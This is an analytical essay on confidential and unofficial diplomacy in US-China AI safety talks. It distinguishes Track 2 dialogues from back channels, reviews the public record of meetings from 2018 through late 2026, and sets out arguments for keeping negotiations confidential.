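# Confidential Back Channels and Public Accountability in International AI Safety Talks

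## What unofficial talks and back channels are

International AI safety talks are meetings where people from different countries discuss how advanced AI could cause serious harm and what governments and companies could do about it. Some participants are serving officials, but many are scientists, retired officials or employees of AI companies. The talks between Americans and Chinese matter most, because the two countries lead in building powerful AI systems and their governments do not trust each other on the subject. Much of the discussion is closed to the public. Defenders argue that people from rival countries speak frankly only in private, while critics want public scrutiny of decisions about a technology that affects everyone. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because diplomats, scholars and journalists use "unofficial", "back channel" and "secret" to mean different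 things.

### The tracks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and whom they represent. Track 1 means official talks between governments. On 14 May 2024, for example, officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department met a Chinese delegation in Geneva to discuss AI risk, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Track 1 also includes meetings of leaders. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had earlier announced plans for a communication line on AI incidents.

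Track 2 means unofficial talks among experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments. While the official delegations were in Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese specialists were discussing AI in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described them as influential experts with close government ties, as Track 2 participants typically are.

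Track 1.5 talks fall in between, with serving officials attending in a personal capacity. The US Institute of Peace (USIP) explains that these officials can go beyond government talking points and test ideas without fear that their comments will become public. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with AI on the agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies and think tanks among the participants, and the Asia Society on the American side. Attending in a "personal capacity" is a convention, and all the participants know that the officials will return to their ministries afterwards.

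The labels date from the Cold War. In 1980, Joseph Montville, then a Middle East specialist at the US State Department, attended a weeklong meeting on US-Soviet relations at the Esalen Institute in California. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and President Carter had halted cultural and educational exchanges in response. Montville recalls in *Track II Diplomacy* that he told the other participants his own work was "Track One diplomacy" and theirs was "Track Two". The term first appeared in print in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article he and the psychiatrist William Davidson published in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1981–82.

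That article loosely defined Track 2 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" based on an appeal to good will and reasonableness. Montville tightened the definition in 1987, and *Track Two Diplomacy* (Montville, 2006) reprints both versions. Under the 1987 definition, Track 2 helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view and without formal bargaining, but it never replaces Track 1. It also educates public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace, which Montville considered the most neglected part of the idea.

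### Why a Track 2 meeting is not a back channel

A back channel is a confidential line between governments that bypasses the official negotiators. The acknowledged negotiation it bypasses is the front channel. In the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, the front channel was the Minsk Group, a mediation effort led by Russia and the United States. Armenia's top national security official then used a back channel, travelling to the Azeri capital and reaching a ceasefire arrangement without the mediators.

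Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, defines back-channel negotiations as officially sanctioned negotiations that the parties conduct in secret, either alongside a front channel or in place of one. Pruitt (2008) uses a broader definition that covers any secret communication between the leaders of opposing groups that aims at a settlement, even between university administrators and student demonstrators. Under both definitions, the people communicating have the power to decide.

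Back-channel negotiators act on government instructions, unlike participants in Track 2 talks. Wanis-St. John finds that back-channel negotiators tend to be closer to the top decision makers than the official negotiators are, and can therefore commit to a tentative agreement more readily. Track 2 participants can promise nothing on a government's behalf. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, George Shultz, US Secretary of State under President Reagan, describes this as the strength of the format because it lets people explore new ways forward "without committing anyone to anything".

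Unofficial talks can become official, however. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, began meeting the imprisoned Nelson Mandela to make discreet contact with the African National Congress. He told President P. W. Botha only later. Botha authorized the talks, which made them official secret negotiations, though the change would not have been visible to an outsider. The Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians also began unofficially, as the initiative of a Norwegian scholar, and ended in 1993 as Track 1 diplomacy, with a handshake on the White House lawn.

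Practitioners do not always keep these terms separate. USIP notes that people often refer to Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues as "back channel" diplomacy, and NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that governments sometimes use Track 2 meetings as back channels. In NPR's example, the US and Chinese militaries stopped talking directly after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, says that the American side floated ideas in Track 2 dialogues about how military contacts might resume, then took those ideas to formal channels and negotiated there. This case is borderline because the ideas came from a government, but "trial balloon" describes it better than "back channel" because the American side used the unofficial meetings to suggest ideas and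 negotiated elsewhere.

Journalists add to the confusion. In July and October 2023, staff of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva. After the *Financial Times* revealed the meetings in January 2024, other outlets described them as secret. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* called them a summit, Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* a "secret meeting", and Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) "clandestine diplomatic talks". Il Sole 24 Ore also relayed a participant's statement that White House, British and Chinese officials had been briefed beforehand, but briefing officials about a meeting is very different from governments sending negotiators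 to it.

Genuine back channels get the same label. *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, introduces them as "top-secret talks". Unofficial talks and back channels probably share the label because a reporter who learns of an unannounced meeting can establish that it was private, but rarely what instructions, if any, the participants had. Confusing the two can harm participants. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, warn that officials may take a participant's remarks for an unauthorized attempt to make foreign policy, and that outsiders may accuse participants of dealing improperly with an adversary.

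### Who takes part in AI talks

Scientists run some of the best-known AI dialogues. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* bring together leading researchers such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who both signed the statements from the Beijing and Venice meetings. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the series to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control starting in 1957.

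Former officials and retired officers dominate other meetings. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of the dialogue's American participants, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, discuss the work as former government officials in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, has taken part in similar talks on military AI.

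The word "unofficial" fits American delegations better than Chinese ones. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. They cite the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer that is funded by the central and Beijing municipal governments and has no obvious American equivalent. They argue that government ties may limit what Chinese participants can say and should affect how others interpret it, but they do not conclude that organizers should exclude such people. At Pugwash, too, Soviet scientists were closer to their government than American scientists were to theirs. Montville says North Korean delegates to Track 2 meetings "could never be considered unofficial".

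Unofficial talks on AI differ from earlier ones on nuclear arms control because they include company staff. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, so outside scientists could advise but had no weapons of their own to limit. Edelman points out that AI is fundamentally a private-sector invention, made with much help from academia, and that no state has a monopoly on it. He adds that "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society groups are not invited. A purely official meeting on AI could therefore leave out the people who build the systems and know most about them. Governments have begun to include company executives in official meetings. In the summer of 2026, the G7 countries brought AI executives to the leaders' table at their summit in Évian, France, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

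The definition of Track 2 also fits less well when companies take part. Like a retired ambassador, a senior employee of an AI company cannot commit a government at an unofficial meeting, but unlike the ambassador, the employee may be able to change how the company tests or releases its systems, without a treaty or a vote. Guest and colleagues expect much of a safety dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organizations afterwards. Employees differ greatly in seniority and influence, so the effect depends on who attends. Still, a meeting with no official standing could affect how companies build AI, which gives the public a stake in it that they did not have in a seminar of physicists.

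### What organizers can hide

Secrecy about a meeting is really several separate decisions. Organizers or governments can hide:

- **That the meeting takes place.** The public learned of the 2023 Geneva meetings only when the press found out about them.
- **Who attends.** Guest and colleagues suggest that organizers might name some participants, withhold other names and say openly that they are doing so.
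- **Who pays.** Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.
- **What people say.** Organizers of unofficial talks almost always protect this in some form.
- **What people agree.** In Track 2 this usually means recommendations. Between governments it can mean commitments.

Organizers can decide each of these differently for the same meeting. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials and experts spent four days in Beijing discussing the digital economy, including AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) makes public the dates, the two host organizations, the delegates and their joint recommendations. The discussion was off the record, so the public can't find out who resisted which point or what the delegates dropped.

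The Chatham House Rule is the best-known tool for keeping part of a meeting confidential. Named after the London policy institute, it lets participants use the information they receive, and even publish it, but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or of any other participant. Practice is often looser than the text. Guest and colleagues treat the Rule as a promise about who said what, and disclosing the list of attendees as a separate choice. When an event needs more protection, Chatham House can hold it "off the record" instead.

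Guest and colleagues note that such a norm would be unusual in official meetings between governments. There the standard product is the readout, one government's own published summary. The other side does not sign it and may publish a different one. After the official Geneva talks of May 2024, the White House readout named the agencies present and described the discussion as "candid and constructive". Hass, looking back two years later, called the same meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that it had failed to deliver meaningful progress. A readout is good evidence that a meeting took place and of what one government wanted the public to think about it. It is weak evidence of how the meeting went. (Organizers of unofficial dialogues sometimes use the same word for a joint statement by participants, which is a different thing.)

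Deniability is a government's ability to disown an idea raised in unofficial or secret talks. Edelman counts it among the merits of Track 2, since governments have "total deniability" about the outcome and can adopt or drop an idea. Shultz used this deniability more than once as Secretary of State, when he told his officials to inform a foreign government that the United States had nothing to do with a Track 2 initiative and did not endorse it.

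Shultz's denials were presumably true. A government that disowns a professor at a conference is usually just stating a fact. But Wanis-St. John describes back-channel go-betweens, including journalists during the Cuban Missile Crisis, who carried out officially sanctioned but deniable diplomacy. A government that disowns such a messenger is misleading its audience, though its denial can sound the same to outsiders as a true one.

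### From whom, and for how long

Calling talks "secret" also does not specify whom they are hidden from. Some governments knew about the 2023 Geneva meetings beforehand, but the public did not. Guest and colleagues think it neither possible nor desirable to hide participants' names from governments, and discuss only whether to hide them from the public. Back channels often exclude people much closer to power. Henry Kissinger, as national security advisor, kept the Secretary of State uninformed about his diplomacy with China and Russia, and Botha initially insisted that other members of his cabinet should not know about the talks with Mandela. Mediators and allied countries can also be excluded, as the Minsk Group was.

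Confidentiality also varies in how long it lasts. The Chatham House Rule has no expiry date. The first of the 2023 Geneva meetings stayed out of the press for about six months. Negotiators often describe their back channels quite freely once the work is over, when the public can judge the result but no longer influence it.

The dispute over confidential AI talks is therefore about which of these things should stay hidden, from whom and for how long. The answer may differ by type of meeting. Guest and colleagues recommend confidentiality for unofficial dialogues among technical experts, but they concede that it can reduce accountability in harmful ways and that it may do more harm than good in meetings between governments.

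## What is publicly known of the US-China AI talks

Americans and Chinese have discussed the risks of AI unofficially since about 2018, some six years before their governments held official talks. The public knows about the unofficial meetings mostly from participants who chose to speak and journalists who found out. Official meetings leave a fuller record because each government usually publishes an account. But the two accounts often differ, and one of the most important claims about the 2026 talks rests on a television interview.

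### Unofficial meetings since 2018

The group that met in Thailand in May 2024 had been working together for years. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop anonymously that one of the experts proposed AI as a topic around 2018. By about 2020, when Jack Shanahan joined, the participants were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalls that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about what such weapons were, and that they saw the difference only after both had written down their definitions.

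The group also ran exercises with invented countries. In one, an algorithm goes wrong and a weapon hits a plane, killing the other country's pilot. The participants quickly recognized that neither the United States nor China would believe the other's claim that such a death was an accident. A country could make the claim credible only by doing a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency beforehand. The Americans therefore went to Thailand hoping to finalize proposed standards for testing military AI, including guidelines for investigating accidents.

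Shanahan and the former official gave their interviews before leaving and asked DefenseScoop to publish only after the meeting, to "protect the process". The Pentagon knew about the meeting before the public did, since the American team met officials from its policy and emerging technology offices before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. DefenseScoop did not name the organizers or any Chinese participant. The former official recalled a remark by "a Chinese official" at one session, so the Chinese side may have included government officials. Because the interviews took place before the meeting, they do not reveal whether the group finished its standards.

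The organizers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which began around 2019, acknowledge it publicly. In mid-2026 R. David Edelman appeared with his Chinese counterpart, Xiao Qian, at a UN conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics. He then discussed the dialogue with Ryan Hass on a Brookings podcast. Edelman said that both countries worry about terrorists and other non-state actors using AI for biological weapons or hacking. Hass described the progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and occasional jumps. Neither man said on the podcast when the group had met, who else belonged to it or what it had drafted.

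The published views of Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggest what she might say in such a meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, summarizes an argument she made the day before President Trump's visit to Beijing began. She called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended narrower work, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. These are one scholar's opinions and do not reveal what anyone said in the closed sessions.

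The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organization, convened the Geneva meetings of July and October 2023. The *Financial Times* revealed them in January 2024 after speaking to several people who knew about them. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, participants said the talks let both sides discuss the risks and encourage investment in safety research. The ultimate aim was to find a scientific path to building more sophisticated AI safely.

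One source claimed that the world could not set international standards for AI safety without an agreement among "this group of actors", and that such an agreement would make it much easier to bring in others. The participants had no mandate to negotiate, so this is a lot to expect of them. The Chinese embassy in London answered the *Financial Times*'s request for comment with a general statement of support for discussing AI governance. Il Sole 24 Ore's account names the companies and Tsinghua University, but it does not name any individual scientist or policy expert or report any agreed result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company staff were senior enough to change anything at their firms.

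Unofficial contacts continued after the official talks lapsed, including the Beijing meetings of October 2025 and August 2026.

### The official talks of 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI. The delegations that met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 came from rather different parts of government. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the officials who usually negotiate on technical AI governance. Chinese agencies for science, economic planning, industry and cyberspace attended in a supporting role.

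Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a specialized channel on AI safety, misuse and security, while Beijing treated the talks as one more way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated talks on climate change. The readouts support this inference. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, but did not specify which misuse. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project or rules.

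Both governments nevertheless described the meeting warmly. The US called it "candid and constructive" and China called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and Geopolitechs judged the tone "fairly positive" on that basis. Hass, the former official who called the same meeting "shambolic", explained why on the Brookings podcast in July 2026. He said the diplomats had not prepared it, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. Hass had left government before the meeting and did not say that he had attended, so his account may be second-hand. It fits the mismatched delegations well, but the public heard it two years after it would have been useful.

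One published result followed the official contact and may have come from it. When Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both sides affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time that American and Chinese leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

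The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the use of AI in the warning and communication systems that inform that decision. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, argued in May 2026 that a total ban on AI in those systems was unrealistic and that the two countries should agree on red lines. He also described human control over nuclear weapons as an existing US-China consensus they could build on. Sun does not speak for his government, but his remark suggests that Chinese experts accept the statement as something both sides agreed to. *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the Geneva meeting with producing the statement. The order of events fits that account, but Hass's description of the meeting is a reason for caution.

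### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Apart from the Lima statement, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after the Geneva meeting. Chinese specialists called publicly for the talks to resume. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked the two governments to revive the Track 1 dialogue. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Shortly before Trump's visit, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

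Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He mentioned the rapid improvement of American models, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. He did not say which officials had done the preparatory work with the Chinese, or when.

China made the first formal announcement on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in answer to a reporter's question that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit had set out what the leaders agreed two days earlier, but Geopolitechs notes that the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue when Guo spoke. Americans learned of it from Guo and from their own officials' interviews.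 The lack of an American announcement is all the more odd because Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements.

The Chinese announcement gave no details of scope or content, and the dialogue took longer to begin than Bessent had expected. He said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, a period that ended in the first half of July, but China did not officially confirm this timetable. On 1 July Hass and Edelman still referred to the official dialogue as a future event, and the exchange that China counted as the first took place on 20 September.

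The two governments' readouts from the same summit differed on other subjects too. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) notes that the Chinese account emphasized Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet left out, and omitted the Chinese commitments on rare earths that the White House highlighted. If one government's readout omits a subject, that is therefore weak evidence that the leaders did not discuss it, or even that they did not agree on it. That government may only have seen no advantage in publishing it.

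### New York and Washington, September 2026

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carries the Chinese readout. Despite the headline, almost all of the readout concerns trade, and only the closing sentence mentions AI, without details. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The leaders of a trade negotiation handled AI at this meeting, whereas security officials and diplomats led the 2024 Geneva talks.

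Over the following days, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The ministry must have meant the first dialogue of the new series, because the two countries had already met in Geneva two years earlier.

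Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its results late on the last night, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit. The Chinese list followed on 26 September, when China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh item of the eight, just above the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta's zoo. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, which compare as follows:

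| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese Foreign Ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
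| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The sentences are so alike that officials almost certainly settled the wording together and then made small changes. Because each government publicly committed itself to nearly the same words, the Washington text is the best-documented understanding on AI in the whole series. The commitments are modest. The governments promised to exchange views and set up a line for warnings, but did not specify in either text what counts as an incident.

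The differences are small but not meaningless. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers normally use the word for systems that far exceed human abilities. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. China's own English version of the list uses "AI" throughout, so it does not follow the shared decision the White House described.

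The dates also differ, since a meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. The word "next" in both versions implies that the governments counted the New York talks as the first exchange, though the public knows almost nothing about what officials said there about AI.

After its list of eight items, the Chinese Foreign Ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. It did not mention AI in that sentence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

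### Trump's guardrails and Bessent's proposals

Trump and his Treasury secretary described the talks very differently. In May, Trump told Fox News that AI guardrails were hard to arrange between competitors, but a moment later he said "we want to have some guardrails". By September he sounded firmer, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice).

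Bessent had by then proposed the notification mechanism to the Chinese. Roytburg concludes that the administration's "public posture and private diplomacy don't fully line up". The contrast is real, but little of it is due to secrecy, since Bessent had already spoken about the proposal in public and the White House confirmed the incident channel the day after her article appeared. He was evidently not running a policy of his own, because he said in a November speech that the dialogue with China had begun "at President Trump's direction" (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, from the Russian state news agency Sputnik).

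Trump could accept a line for reporting accidents and an exchange of views and still refuse rules that might slow American companies, because neither would stop a company from building or releasing a model. Slowing American companies seems to have been his main concern. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

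Trump's account of the Chinese position is harder to defend. In the same post he wrote that leaving AI where it was "is China's position also". Hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi called for the development of AI to remain "always under human control". China had also launched an international organization for AI cooperation in July. Xi's sentence is vague enough to fit many policies, but it does not support the claim that China wanted nothing new. The public could compare the two leaders' accounts on the same day because both spoke on the record.

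### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It came just after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng reports that Trump talked about Iran, trade and American farmers in his opening remarks.

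The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he called one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview his wording had changed to "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

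These versions would allow different things. Suppose a general orders an attack, and during the battle a drone selects and strikes a target with no human involved in that military decision. This would break the first version of the rule but arguably comply with the last, since a human launched the operation. Bessent also did not explain what "involved" means. It could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only that a person can call it off.

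China's published account does not settle the matter. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The sentence does not mention military decisions. Xinhua presents it as Xi's opinion, whereas it reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship. Xi had also used nearly the same phrase about human control in Washington two months earlier, so it is poor evidence of a new understanding in Shenzhen.

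Bessent may still have been right. He had travelled to China for the meeting, and Chinese readouts leave out points that Washington considers settled, as happened with rare earths in May. He had also raised the idea earlier, in his speech of 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". However, exchanging practices is a much weaker commitment than a rule that both presidents accept.

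As of early December 2026, Bessent's description appears to be the main public evidence for the Shenzhen understanding. Reuters quoted no document. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" might refer to a written text or might just be loose speech. The understanding would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear statement, since it would apply to conventional forces, but its public basis is much weaker. The White House announced the 2024 statement in a formal sentence, and Chinese experts have since treated it as a consensus. Until either government publishes its terms, the newer understanding is best treated as one senior official's report of a conversation.

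### Did the dialogue meet in November?

The governments had promised another exchange on AI by or in November, and the signals that month were mixed. On 6 November He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and Greer. Xinhua's readout, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covers trade and does not mention AI.

Bessent gave more detail four days later in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that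 the exchange had not yet taken place on 17 November and that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel.

It is unclear whether the dialogue then met. Neither Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session. Officials may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which would fit Bessent's speech. They may also have met separately without announcing it, or missed the date.

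In 2026 the two governments also created a parallel body, the Board of Trade. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry made the date and format public on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit. If the AI dialogue had met by then, one might expect China to have mentioned it too. This is only weak evidence that it had not met, since the ministry had its own reasons to publicize progress on tariffs. The AI dialogue could also have met later in the month.

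Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters links that meeting to tariff cuts and the trade truce. It does not say whether the two presidents will put the understanding on military AI in writing.

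## The case for confidential talks

Many defenders of confidential AI talks have taken part in such talks or dealt with China for the US government. They do not assume the two countries trust each other. R. David Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the dialogue with Tsinghua rests on mutual interest. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues from American self-interest alone. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* her view that talking is how the United States learns where China is going with AI and where it is failing.

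Defenders also point to the danger of delay. *Back Channel Negotiations* uses game theory to describe "Dangerous Waiting", in which two enemies remain at risk of fighting until both agree to de-escalate. The paper concludes that back channels have drawbacks but are, on balance, an effective way out. Its example is the exchange of threats between the United States and North Korea. Edelman sees similar urgency in AI and finds it significant that people in Beijing now say the technology is moving faster than their government can.

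### Testing an idea without owning it

Negotiators find it hard to take back an official proposal. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, cites an old rule of front-channel bargaining that nobody may withdraw a concession. A negotiator who wants to test a compromise must therefore make an offer that can't be taken back, and the other side can refuse it and then use it as the starting point for its next demand. In a back channel, both sides usually understand that either can withdraw a proposal.

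A NASA procurement officer gave Pruitt a small example. Teams from the agency and a company were deadlocked, so the company's negotiator invited his government counterpart out for coffee. They ended up talking in an office instead, where they discussed splitting the difference. The official named a figure, and the company's negotiator thought he could "sell" it to his people. Neither had to make the first concession in front of his own team.

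The same freedom can matter in much larger negotiations. In 1995, Israeli and Palestinian negotiators secretly discussed cooperation between their intelligence services, which no one had considered in the official talks. One of the Palestinian negotiators told Wanis-St. John that secrecy had let them "model daring ideas".

Track 2 participants have even more freedom because they have no authority to make offers. Edelman compares their work to that of a UN group of government experts on cybersecurity he took part in for years. The experts tried to anticipate where policy was going and to reach common understandings, which governments were free to ignore. He adds that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question.

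Deniability is a stronger reason to keep talks confidential than the point about time, which supports unofficial work in general, including published research. If a former White House official publicly suggested that the United States delay the release of a powerful model, Chinese readers and critics in Washington might take the suggestion for an American offer. In a private meeting, people can discuss whether the idea would work before anyone has to defend it.

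### Admitting a weakness or an accident

People who work on AI safety need to learn from failures, which few organizations like to publicize. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) recommend that American and Chinese participants share lessons from implementing safety practices, such as risk assessments and outside audits before a model's release. They also suggest discussing how accidents or misuse could lead to catastrophe. An employee who describes a failed safety test in public may embarrass her company and help its competitors, but in a closed meeting she can describe it to people who may face the same problem.

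Governments have similar reasons for discretion. Jack Shanahan's group found that a rival may not believe a deadly AI failure was an accident. A private warning in the first hours might be more believable than a later public statement, because the government would not yet have a version of events to defend. The incident channel will be useful only if officials are willing to give such warnings.

Confidentiality makes an admission safer at home by hiding it from the public, but the rival still hears it and could exploit it. Chu herself asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her question may persuade sceptics in Washington that talks are worth having, but it also gives a Chinese scientist who reads it good reason to say less at the next meeting.

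### Escaping the home audience

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, explains why a leader's own public can make an agreement harder to reach. He describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign counterparts and with domestic groups, and any agreement has to satisfy both. He calls the agreements that would win enough support at home the "win-set". That support can be a vote in the legislature or the cooperation of an army, a ministry or a trade union, so the idea applies to dictatorships as well as democracies.

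Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose they are negotiating a deadline for reporting AI incidents. Powerful groups in the first country would accept any deadline from one to five days, and those in the second would accept four to ten days. The negotiators can settle on four or five. If publicity then stirs up opponents in the first country, and its leaders can no longer accept more than three days, no agreement is possible.

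Putnam argues that publicity often has this effect because it brings in people who have little to lose if the talks fail. Publicity seems to have reduced both sides' flexibility in the Panama Canal negotiations, and he gives this as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. His most striking case is the exchange of arms for hostages that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted in the 1980s. The negotiations collapsed as soon as they became public. This shows how much secrecy can matter, but it is an awkward example for defenders of secrecy, since many people would say the public was right to stop the deal.

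Secrecy can also weaken a negotiator's leverage. A small win-set (the range of agreements that could be ratified at home) helps in bargaining because the negotiator can say that the legislature would never accept the other side's terms. The Carter administration repeatedly told Panama that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. Such a warning is more convincing when the other side knows the senators are following the talks. Negotiators therefore have the most reason to choose secrecy when they care more about reaching an agreement than about getting the best possible terms.

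Publicity may also change how negotiators behave. In *Open-door or closed-door?*, Stasavage (2004) accepts that openness can help the public hold officials to account, but uses game theory to examine its possible drawbacks. The main worry is posturing, in which negotiators take a hard line to impress people at home even though a softer one would serve those people better.

*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models one way this could happen. Two negotiators each work for an employer who does not know how skilled they are at judging what the opponent wants. When the employers can watch the whole negotiation, the less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would behind closed doors. They do this to protect their reputations, since toughness can look like knowledge that the opponent will give way. In the model, closed doors hide the discussion from the employers but not the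 result.

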